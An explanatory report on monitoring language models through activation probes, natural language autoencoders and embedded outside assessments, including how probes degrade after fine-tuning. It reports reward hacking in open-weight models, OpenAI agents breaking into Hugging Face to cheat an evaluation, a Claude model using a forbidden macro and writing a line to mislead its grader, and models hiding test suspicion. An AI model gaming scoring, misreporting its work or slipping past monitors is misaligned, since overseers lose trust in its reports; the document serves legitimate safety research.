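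Someone also has to be responsible for reviewing a probe's flags, because the probe is of little use if nobody reads them. According to TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends settling three things before connecting an agent to real data: who monitors its behaviour, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

Companies can now buy much of this ready-made. In October 2026, Goodfire launched its monitors through the host Baseten. A month earlier, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) described probes that catch a model cheating to earn its reward. Goodfire reported that its monitor for Kimi K3 caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. The monitor costs about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 and about $200,000 for monitors that run outside the model.

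At that price, a company could afford to check everything. The false alarms are the problem, because attacks are rare. Suppose a host serves a million sessions and 100 of them are malicious:

- The monitor catches 93% of the 100 malicious sessions, which is 93.
- It also flags 5.5% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is about 55,000.
- Only 93 of about 55,100 flags are right, or 0.17%.

About one flag in 590 is a real attack, even though the monitor catches nearly every attack. If the host suspended every flagged account, almost everyone it cut off would be innocent. Checking every flag by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 4,600 hours.

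A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. The better solution is a second review stage for the flagged sessions, like those the closed developers use. The most expensive external monitor costs $200,000 per million exchanges, which is too much for most companies. If it read only the 5.5% that the probe flags, it would cost about $11,000, assuming flagged sessions are of average length. With the cheaper external monitor as the second stage, the whole system would cost less than $500 per million exchanges.

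Suppose the second monitor flags 95% of the real attacks that the probe sends it and 2% of the harmless sessions. It would flag 88 attacks and about 1,100 harmless sessions, so about 7% of its flags would be right. People could review those 1,200 sessions, and would still need to before anyone suspended an account. The real results might be worse, because the harmless sessions that the probe wrongly flags are probably the hardest to classify. For example, a security firm testing its own network does much the same things as an attacker, and the second monitor may be no better than the probe at telling them apart. It also can't catch the seven attacks that the probe missed.

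McKenzie and colleagues tested a two-stage system in which a probe scores every conversation and a second monitor reads some of them. The system usually beat either stage alone for the same amount of computation. When the second monitor was a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights, it performed as well reading only 40% of the conversations as it did alone reading all of them. It read the conversations with scores nearest the middle, where the probe was least certain. That worked on test data in which half the conversations were high-stakes. Where one session in 10,000 is malicious, nearly all the conversations with middling scores are harmless, so a host would do better to send the second monitor those with the highest scores.

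The proportion of attacks varies a lot between companies. If one session in 100 were malicious, about 15% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. The bank might get closer to this by monitoring only sessions in which the agent reads emails or web pages from strangers, since planted instructions come from those sources. This costs the bank nothing and may improve the quality of the flags more than a better probe would.

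### Does the monitor need the original activations?

If a host has no monitors for an open-weight model's internal states, a company that rents the model there can still download the weights and rerun its saved conversations. But the rerun will differ from the original if the company doesn't know exactly how the host formatted the conversation or what instructions the host added.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much such differences matter. They gave four open-weight models forum posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with a hint about which answer the user favoured. Each monitor was a LoRA adapter that switched on after the conversation and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the hint had changed the model's answer. It could draw on many layers at once, so it was more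 powerful than a linear probe. They trained one monitor on the original conversations and others on altered versions, always to predict what the model had done in the original. The table gives the AUC for each version.

| What the monitor read | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The same words, packed into a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
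| The same conversation with an added instruction at the start | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| A paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

On this task, the original never beat the best altered version by more than 0.014, and an exact rerun was practically as good as the live activations. This suggests that a deployer with an uncooperative host can still have a monitor that works well, even if it gets the host's formatting slightly wrong. The deployer would have to keep the exact text and train the monitor on reruns made in the same way, as Oldfield and colleagues did. A bank that stores only reworded transcripts, perhaps for privacy, would probably lose much more performance.

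Every monitor did worse in borderline cases, where rewording a post would have changed the answer the model gives without the hint, but the monitor trained on the original activations often had a larger lead there. The model's decision in these cases depended on small details, and a company investigating an incident may well care about these cases most.

None of this helps a company without the weights, such as a customer of a closed model. Every version in the experiment went through the model that had produced the original answer, and such a customer can't do that. It could run its transcripts through an open-weight model and train a probe on that model's activations, but Oldfield and colleagues did not test this. They cite recent studies in which monitors with access to activations did no better than text-only monitors, so the customer might gain nothing over an ordinary text classifier.

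Some providers of closed models report the probability the model gave each possible token, which reveals a little about its internal state. Oldfield and colleagues tested a monitor that used only the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers. On the forum posts, it reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96. They also tested it on a coding agent that had read a planted note telling it to accept a change to a program. There, the AUC was 0.82 for Gemma 4 12B, slightly above that of the monitor trained on the original activations, but 0.56 for Qwen3 14B, barely better than guessing. The method works only when the model chooses between fixed answers, which an agent at a bank rarely does.

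## What can outside researchers learn from the weights?

With an open-weight model, outside researchers can record activations at any layer on any text, train a probe on them and test the probe on new cases. Researchers who study a closed model through a paid interface can only send text and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens.

Researchers with access to the weights can also compare two versions of a model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, compares a frozen copy of a model with a copy that was trained further. Both copies received the same correct answers, token for token, so any difference in their activations had to come from the training.

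Another group can also repeat the work by downloading the same weights and running the same test, whereas a closed model's provider may change or retire the model before anyone checks a claim about it.

### Reward hacking in three open-weight models

Reward hacking means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests can also get the reward by finding the answer key. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire describes this as an unusually stark case of a common problem. In September, it reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three widely used agent benchmarks. The rate varied by model and benchmark.

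Those rates depend on a broad idea of hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution when told to solve the problem, which is plainly cheating. They also include reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that the task is an evaluation. A model can do either and still complete the work honestly, so the share of runs with outright cheating may be well below the reported rates.

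To find a sign of hacking inside the models, Goodfire used simple synthetic examples of code and a method called difference in means. The method averages the activations for examples with the behaviour and for examples without it, and subtracts:

w = mean(h with cheating) − mean(h without cheating)

Suppose again that activations had only three numbers. If the cheating examples average (3, 1, 0) and the honest ones average (1, 1, 2), then w = (2, 0, −2). A new activation of (2, 5, 0) scores 4, and one of (0, 5, 2) scores −4. The middle number has no effect because its average was the same in both groups.

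Goodfire then looked for the internet text that scored highest. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another was about a program that turned aerial photographs into street maps and used a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither resembles the coding examples, so the direction probably represents something like cheating in general.

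Goodfire concludes that models "know" when they are reward hacking, which goes further than this evidence supports. The direction responds to text about other people's cheating, so a high score during a task might only mean that the model has been reading or writing about tests and graders. Goodfire can partly answer this objection, because its probes caught hacks that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed, and they worked well beyond their training data. The LessWrong post's title states a less favourable conclusion about probes.

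Hacking was also so common in Goodfire's tests that false alarms would matter much less there than in most live services. Goodfire, which sells monitors, suggests using the probes to pause runs in progress and to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating, so that developers can fix them before training further. Only an organisation training a model can do this. A university group that downloads Kimi K3 can confirm that the model hacks but can't correct the training that caused this.

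### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its maker thought to look for. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, which avoid this limitation by describing an activation in ordinary English.

An autoencoder of this kind consists of two language models, both initialized as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and predicts the vector. Training rewards the pair for minimizing the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The idea is that a description can help reduce this distance only if it contains information about the activation.

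The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and reconstructing from the description gives 30, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders that Anthropic evaluated for its Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE doesn't measure whether a description is readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, some early runs began producing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

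The descriptions have helped explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its activations contained references to Russian well before it replied, as if it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shortcut in code) after being told not to, then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented that line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model never mentioned this in its written output.

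Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, reading 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed such signs, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Two of 50 real coding sessions also showed them, and both were about designing evaluations. Anthropic could make this comparison because it holds records of real use. A researcher with only the weights can run the tests but has no real conversations to compare them with.

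Anthropic released its training code, along with trained autoencoders for four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, the 12- and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, and Llama-3.3-70B. The trained autoencoders save outsiders a lot of computing, since the main stage of training for the larger Gemma took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, lets people try autoencoders in a browser.

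*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses the released tools to compare versions of a model. The team, at the University of Southern Denmark, took models that one of its members had released, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions named most of the secret words. They often did so from tokens before the user's question, so the auditor didn't need a clever prompt.

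The method was less successful with models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, investments or extreme sports. An AI investigator used the descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had taught, and averaged 2.67 on a scale of 1 to 5. An investigator that could only chat with the models scored 1.80. An existing method of comparing activations, which requires no training, scored 3.55.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One named a particular Korean chronicle when the text discussed Korean historical records but never mentioned that chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions considerably more accurate by rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training. When they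 applied that reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

A subtler problem is that the verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which such tools often drew on their own knowledge, and in which the conversation's text alone was enough to pass the existing benchmarks. Bazzani, an Anthropic fellow, and Mossing, an Anthropic employee, designed a test that the text alone would not solve. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the model doesn't give when asked.

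Live monitoring would take too much computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every activation in a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read much longer conversations in full. An autoencoder is better suited to investigating a few suspicious transcripts that a method that uses less computation has already flagged.

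### When the training data is public too

Anthropic could trace the Russian replies to bad examples because it had the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out. The non-profit institute Ai2, however, publishes its Olmo 3 model with snapshots saved during training, the recipes for repeating each stage, and Dolci, the dataset used for preference training. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better.

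In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used these materials. Preference training had made Olmo more capable overall but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to answer pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested whether targeted changes to the data reduced the problem without losing the general improvement.

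Before a full training run, Goodfire's method predicts which behaviours a dataset will strengthen, so it can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. One was a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. That change is harmless, but the method could also reveal a dangerous one that no existing test covers.

With only the weights from before and after preference training, Goodfire could have measured the rise in harmful compliance and perhaps found a matching change in the activations, but it would have had to guess at the cause. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, credits Olmo's fully reproducible pipeline, which let the team change one part and compare the result with Ai2's official version. The argument is sound, though Ai2 has an obvious interest in publicising it.

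An autoencoder can make up for some of the missing data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an AI investigator on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide this. With an autoencoder, the investigator could find the root cause of the behavior without seeing any training data. Some descriptions named the invented academic study from which the model had learned about the flaws.

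An outsider would have a harder time finding the relevant signal. The team read a layer where earlier work had located it, and the scoring flaws did not appear in the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer. Each autoencoder released for the open models reads just one layer, and someone investigating an unfamiliar problem wouldn't know whether it was the right one.

### Access to closed models by agreement

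Outsiders can study a closed model's internals if the developer gives them access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as groups that would work inside the company.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safeguards during training, evaluations and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans for two other groups. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to snapshots of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

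Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The full version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

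Under its terms, Apollo can publish what employees tell its staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. In the principles it published for outside assessors in September, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

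Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

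| Arrangement | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Paid interface to a closed model | Answers and sometimes token probabilities | Findings about behaviour, which others can repeat until the provider changes the model |
| Open weights | Activations, probes and differences between released versions | Findings, probes and code that others can rerun |
| Open weights, training data and snapshots | Which training examples caused a behaviour | The same, plus the examples responsible |
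| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Selected models, training runs and internal records, depending on the group | A report that OpenAI reviews first and that nobody outside can repeat |

Neither kind of access replaces the other. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3 and check Goodfire's hacking rates. Readers won't be able to check Apollo's conclusions this way, so they will have to rely on Apollo's judgement and its account of what OpenAI withheld.

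But the embedded groups will see things that weights don't contain. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model misses risks that arise while the developer is still using it internally. Such tests also can't show whether the developer's monitors cover every use, or how its staff respond to a warning. Apollo was writing about closed models, but the argument applies equally to a typical open-weight release, which includes little besides the finished model.

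### Studying a model and monitoring its use

A researcher who downloads a model can choose prompts, run them on a private copy and read the activations. The researcher receives no data from other people's copies, including any that a criminal may be using to write malware. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper treats both as basic facts about open weights. He thinks it is hard to overstate how beneficial the resulting safety research is, but warns that nobody has a central, reliable way to monitor what the models do.

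Outside researchers produce tools and warnings for others to act on. A probe for reward hacking or a scanner for altered models protects nobody until a host or deployer installs it. Baseten's customers can now install Goodfire's monitors, for example. A warning can be useful without any installation. A company that plans to have Kimi K3 write software could read Goodfire's results and decide to hide some of its tests from the agent.

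If a model behaves differently when its prompts look like a test, a researcher's results from a private copy may also be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when a bank uses it. The researcher can rewrite the prompts to be more realistic, which tended to reduce signs that Opus 4.6 was treating them as possible tests. To check whether the prompts are realistic enough, the researcher needs examples of real use, which a deployer would have to supply.

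### Do the findings carry over to other models?

A probe's coefficients don't carry over between unrelated models. Each model arranges information differently in its activations, and the activation vectors often differ in length, so a probe built for Kimi K3 would either give meaningless results on GLM 5.2 or fail to run. Researchers may be able to reuse the method for building a probe, and perhaps the general finding.

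The methods have worked on both open-weight and closed models. Natural language autoencoders worked on three closed Claude models and on open-weight models from three other companies. Linear probes work on Llama, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic use probes on their own closed models. There is less evidence that particular findings also apply to closed models. Reward hacking occurs in closed models, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but Goodfire's rates of 50% to 96% come from three open-weight models, and closed developers may train theirs differently. The most direct check would be to run the same tests on a closed model's activations, which requires the developer's permission. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI could provide this comparison if OpenAI lets Goodfire publish it.

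One result from Qwen3-8B has already failed to carry over to a more capable model. Qwen3-8B was poor at judging a writer's native language or a book's period from the text, so descriptions of its activations helped a lot. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the same texts to Claude Opus 4.8, it was much more accurate from the text alone, so an autoencoder had less to add. They expect these tests to suit only models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability. Much open research uses small models because they are cheap to run, so this problem could affect a lot of it.

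An autoencoder built for one version of a model can fail on another. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried each released autoencoder on 20 light fine-tunes of the model it was built for. On prompts about the secret word, the FVE rose by about 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and hardly changed for the Gemma models, but it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for Llama-3.3-70B. In a similar test on twelve fine-tuned models, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the descriptions named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of the positions read, which is enough for an auditor who reads many descriptions to find the word. But the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from the same family that was trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code.

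## Does a probe still work after ordinary fine-tuning?

People often run a modified version of an open-weight model instead of the developer's original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranges 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, which link each derivative to the model it was fine-tuned, quantized or merged from. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives in a tree five generations deep. Hugging Face counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, and Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

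If one probe worked on a model and all its fine-tuned versions, a developer could train it once and publish it with the weights. This depends on whether the signal the probe detects stays in the same place in the model's activations after fine-tuning.

### How fine-tuning can break a probe

A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one fixed direction, given by its coefficients w. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, w is (1, 0), and the probe flags scores above 1 (leaving out the constant and the sigmoid). Harmful requests produce (2, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), so they score 2 and 0. The table lists four things fine-tuning could do.

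| Harmful requests now produce | Harmless requests now produce | Old probe's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | The probe works as before |
| (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | The old probe fails, but a new one with w = (0, 1) would work |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | No probe can tell the two apart |
| (0.5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | 0.5 and −1.5 | The order is right, but the threshold now misses every harmful request |

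The second row shows drift, where the signal has moved, and the third shows erasure, where the model no longer computes it. Retraining the probe can fix drift but not erasure. The problem in the last row is easy to miss in testing, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold and would still be a perfect 1.

### Duan's test of 2,520 cases

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes monitored four things: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. Each probe read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers.

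Duan applied twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on refusing unsafe requests, or on rewriting text to remove personal information. Another three were the same adapters merged permanently into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model, here for safety. For each case Duan computed:

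ΔAUC = AUC after the update − AUC before it

A fall in AUC of 0.05 or more counts as a large drop, and a probe whose AUC ends below 0.70 counts as unusable. A probe that goes from 0.95 to 0.89 has had a large drop (ΔAUC = −0.06) but might still be worth running.

| Update | Cases | Median ΔAUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
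| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization did little harm to probe performance, presumably because its designers aim to keep the model's behaviour the same. This helps anyone who publishes a probe, because many derivatives are just quantized copies, including 13 of Granite 3.1's 18 direct descendants. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, and it caused a large drop in performance in roughly half the cases. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change to the model and not from the way it is served.

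The number of cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 2,520 come from 21 updated models, and many differ only in the layer or in the sample of examples used to train the probe. The fine-tuning figures come from only eight separate adapters. Duan did retrain the safety adapter with different random seeds, and the median ΔAUC varied by at most 0.024. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite the small number of models, but the exact percentages may not apply to other fine-tunes.

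The monitors differed a lot too. These figures cover all twelve updates:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median ΔAUC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.99 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

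Quantization accounted for a third of the cases but only 16 of the 768 large drops, so these averages understate the effect of fine-tuning. Duan's counts imply that at least 82% of the privacy probes had a large drop after fine-tuning, and 43% became unusable. At most 12% of the refusal probes had a large drop, and none became unusable.

Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they look for a narrow detail, an actual name or number, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad idea such as harm. The privacy probes also started with the lowest AUC, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to handle personal information differently. That training can't be the whole explanation, because in a later test the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under each of three updates.

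AUC understates the damage to the high-stakes monitor. The monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. Probes that read the model's response may also be more fragile than those that read the prompt. In a small comparison of 12 cases, Duan found that response probes lost 0.082 in AUC, while prompt probes lost 0.030.

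### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The median new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC. For example, if a probe's AUC had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a new probe with that recovery rate would reach about 0.898. The updated models were still computing nearly everything the probes needed, so most of the loss came from drift.

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) also found that training tends to preserve this kind of information. They trained probes on base models, which have not yet been taught to follow instructions. Many of these probes also worked on the instruction-tuned versions, where they could read information that the models normally refuse to give.

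*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained to detect true statements on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B still worked on the instruction-tuned version. On six sets of statements, their accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of probes trained on the tuned model. The base model's refusal direction transferred less well. Adding it to the tuned model's activations made the model refuse only 8% of the harmless requests in the test, while adding the tuned model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of them.

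Duan's refusal probe was the most stable of the four, which seems to contradict this finding. The difference may be in what the probe detects. It was tested on a public set called XSTest, where it separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It doesn't detect whether the model is about to refuse. Fine-tuning doesn't change whether a prompt is safe, whereas refusal is a behaviour that training instils. A probe that predicts behaviour may therefore need checking more often than one that classifies requests.

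### Do other tests and larger models agree?

Bakker and Louizos (2026), both at Qualcomm, repeated part of Duan's experiment in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on only 256 or 512 examples about refusing requests, then tested older XSTest probes on them. Probe performance fell by an average of 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger. Quantization alone lowered performance by 0.02 to 0.04 on the smaller model and had almost no effect on the larger.

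This experiment supports Duan's main result but differs on two details. XSTest probes were stable in Duan's experiment but clearly unstable in this one, though both used Qwen2.5-7B. QLoRA was also no worse than ordinary LoRA overall in this experiment. Duan's QLoRA runs may have looked so damaging compared with the LoRA average because they used only safety data.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which covers four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each has an instruction-tuned version and a distilled version, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Probes trained on the base models worked on both versions, with AUC on XSTest changing by between −0.011 and +0.027.

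The probes still worked even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. If the two groups of activations formed equal round clouds and nothing else had changed, a probe that was off by an angle θ would keep cos θ of the separation between them. For 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. On the distilled models the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's coefficients, where it can't affect the score. In the first row of the toy example, the direction turns by 27° and the scores stay the same. The angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked, so an operator has to test the probe itself.

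Even here, the probes had a good AUC but produced more false positives at the same threshold. They flagged 29–42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones.

It is unclear why training on 800,000 examples did less damage than training on 256. Model size doesn't obviously explain it, since the probes also carried over at 7 billion weights. Probe design may matter more. Duan read the final token of a chat-formatted prompt at fixed layers. That token comes just before the model answers, where refusal training might have the most effect. The distillation experiments averaged over eight tokens of plain text and used the layer that worked best on the training data. Settling this would require testing both designs on the same fine-tuned models.

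Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They fine-tuned models on invented documents to instill habits such as self-promotion, then applied truth probes trained on the original models to the fine-tuned ones. The AUC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B. A probe for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, still had an AUC of 1.000 after fine-tuning, but this was a single run on an easier test.

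These results suggest that larger models might be more stable, though the models also come from different families. The invented documents also made the models treat other made-up things as real, so some of the fall on Qwen may be the probe correctly detecting a changed belief. On Llama, the AUC held steady, but the average gap between the probe's scores for real and made-up things shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points, so a threshold set on the original model could easily fail.

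### Repairing a probe without labels

If the signal has only moved, it should be possible to move it back. Duan's repair works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary texts. They need no labels, and they should be different from the texts used to test the probe.
2. Run each text through the original model and the updated one, and record both activations at the layer the probe reads.
3. Fit a map, A, that brings each new activation as close as possible to the old activation for the same text.
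4. When monitoring the updated model, apply A to each activation and give the result to the old probe.

The new score is sigmoid(w · (A h) + b), where h is the updated model's activation and A maps it back to the original model's activation space. In the toy example of drift, A turns (0, 2) back into (2, 0), so the probe's value before the sigmoid is again 2. The same A works for every probe that reads that layer.

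Duan tried this on 216 cases. In 105 the probe didn't need repair, and in the other 111 the repair succeeded. The criterion was lenient, because a probe passed if it regained half its lost AUC or ended above 0.70. But the probes that had degraded most recovered much more than the criterion required. The privacy probes returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan mismatched the pairs of activations or used a random rotation as the map, the probes got worse, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same text.

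Duan reports that none of the 111 probes needed its scores recalibrated. Since the criterion was AUC, this doesn't show that the old threshold still gives the same false-positive rate. An operator should measure that rate again after the repair.

A similar map can also carry a probe between unrelated models, whose activations are otherwise incompatible. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted rotations using 600 unlabelled sentences and tested 30 pairings of six models. On three tasks that involved classifying the input, the probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their AUC above chance level (0.5). On XSTest, for example, AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.97. It fell further for probes for sycophancy (changing an answer to agree with the user), from 0.78 to 0.71. The models were often sycophantic in different cases, so a probe trained on one model's behaviour was partly wrong about another's.

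Two of their findings could help a developer design a probe for other people's derivatives. Difference-in-means probes generally transferred better than logistic regression, which can overweight small variations peculiar to one model. Rigid rotations also transferred probes better than more flexible maps, even though those maps matched the 600 sentences more closely.

Bakker and Louizos try to avoid the need for repair. Their probe reads the angles between an activation and the activations for a fixed set of reference texts, rather than the activation itself, and combines these angles across six layers. After the refusal training, these probes lost at most 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.042 on Qwen2.5-3B, much less than ordinary probes. Some of the advantage may come from combining six layers, because a version that used angles at one layer did worse than an ordinary probe in most tests on the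 7B model. The probe worked with the original model's reference activations, so a developer could publish those activations with the probe, and a modifier would not have to run the original model.

### Who can make the repair?

Duan's repair requires both versions of the model. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has both, because the original is public and the new version is their own. A host that serves customers' fine-tuned models also has both. The original developer can repair its probe for derivatives that people upload, but not for those they keep private. A deployer that rents a fine-tuned model can't repair a probe this way unless the host or whoever fine-tuned the model shares the weights.

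A bank that fine-tunes its agent on customer-service records could therefore repair the probe itself, but it would first have to notice that the probe needs repair. A stale probe still produces scores, and the bank could mistake a drop in flags for a drop in incidents. The bank also needs some labelled examples to check the probe before and after the repair. If it has enough of them, it may as well train a new probe, which Alpman and Altun say takes few resources and is usually preferable when the original labelled texts are available. A developer that wants its probe to work on derivative models should therefore consider publishing the labelled examples as well as the coefficients.

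The person making the repair also has to know which model the probe came from. That can be hard with a derivative several generations old, or one made by merging several models. Hugging Face has a field for a model's parent, but it relies on people to fill it in. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of the models there had no model card, the document that describes a model and its uses.

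A host with thousands of fine-tuned models may not be able to test every probe on every model. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by their risk of failing, using only information available before the updated model is tested. When 30% of the probes could be checked, this ranking helped find up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than the strongest simple method. The predictor was only slightly better than a lookup table on a base model it had not seen, so a host would first need some test results from each base model.

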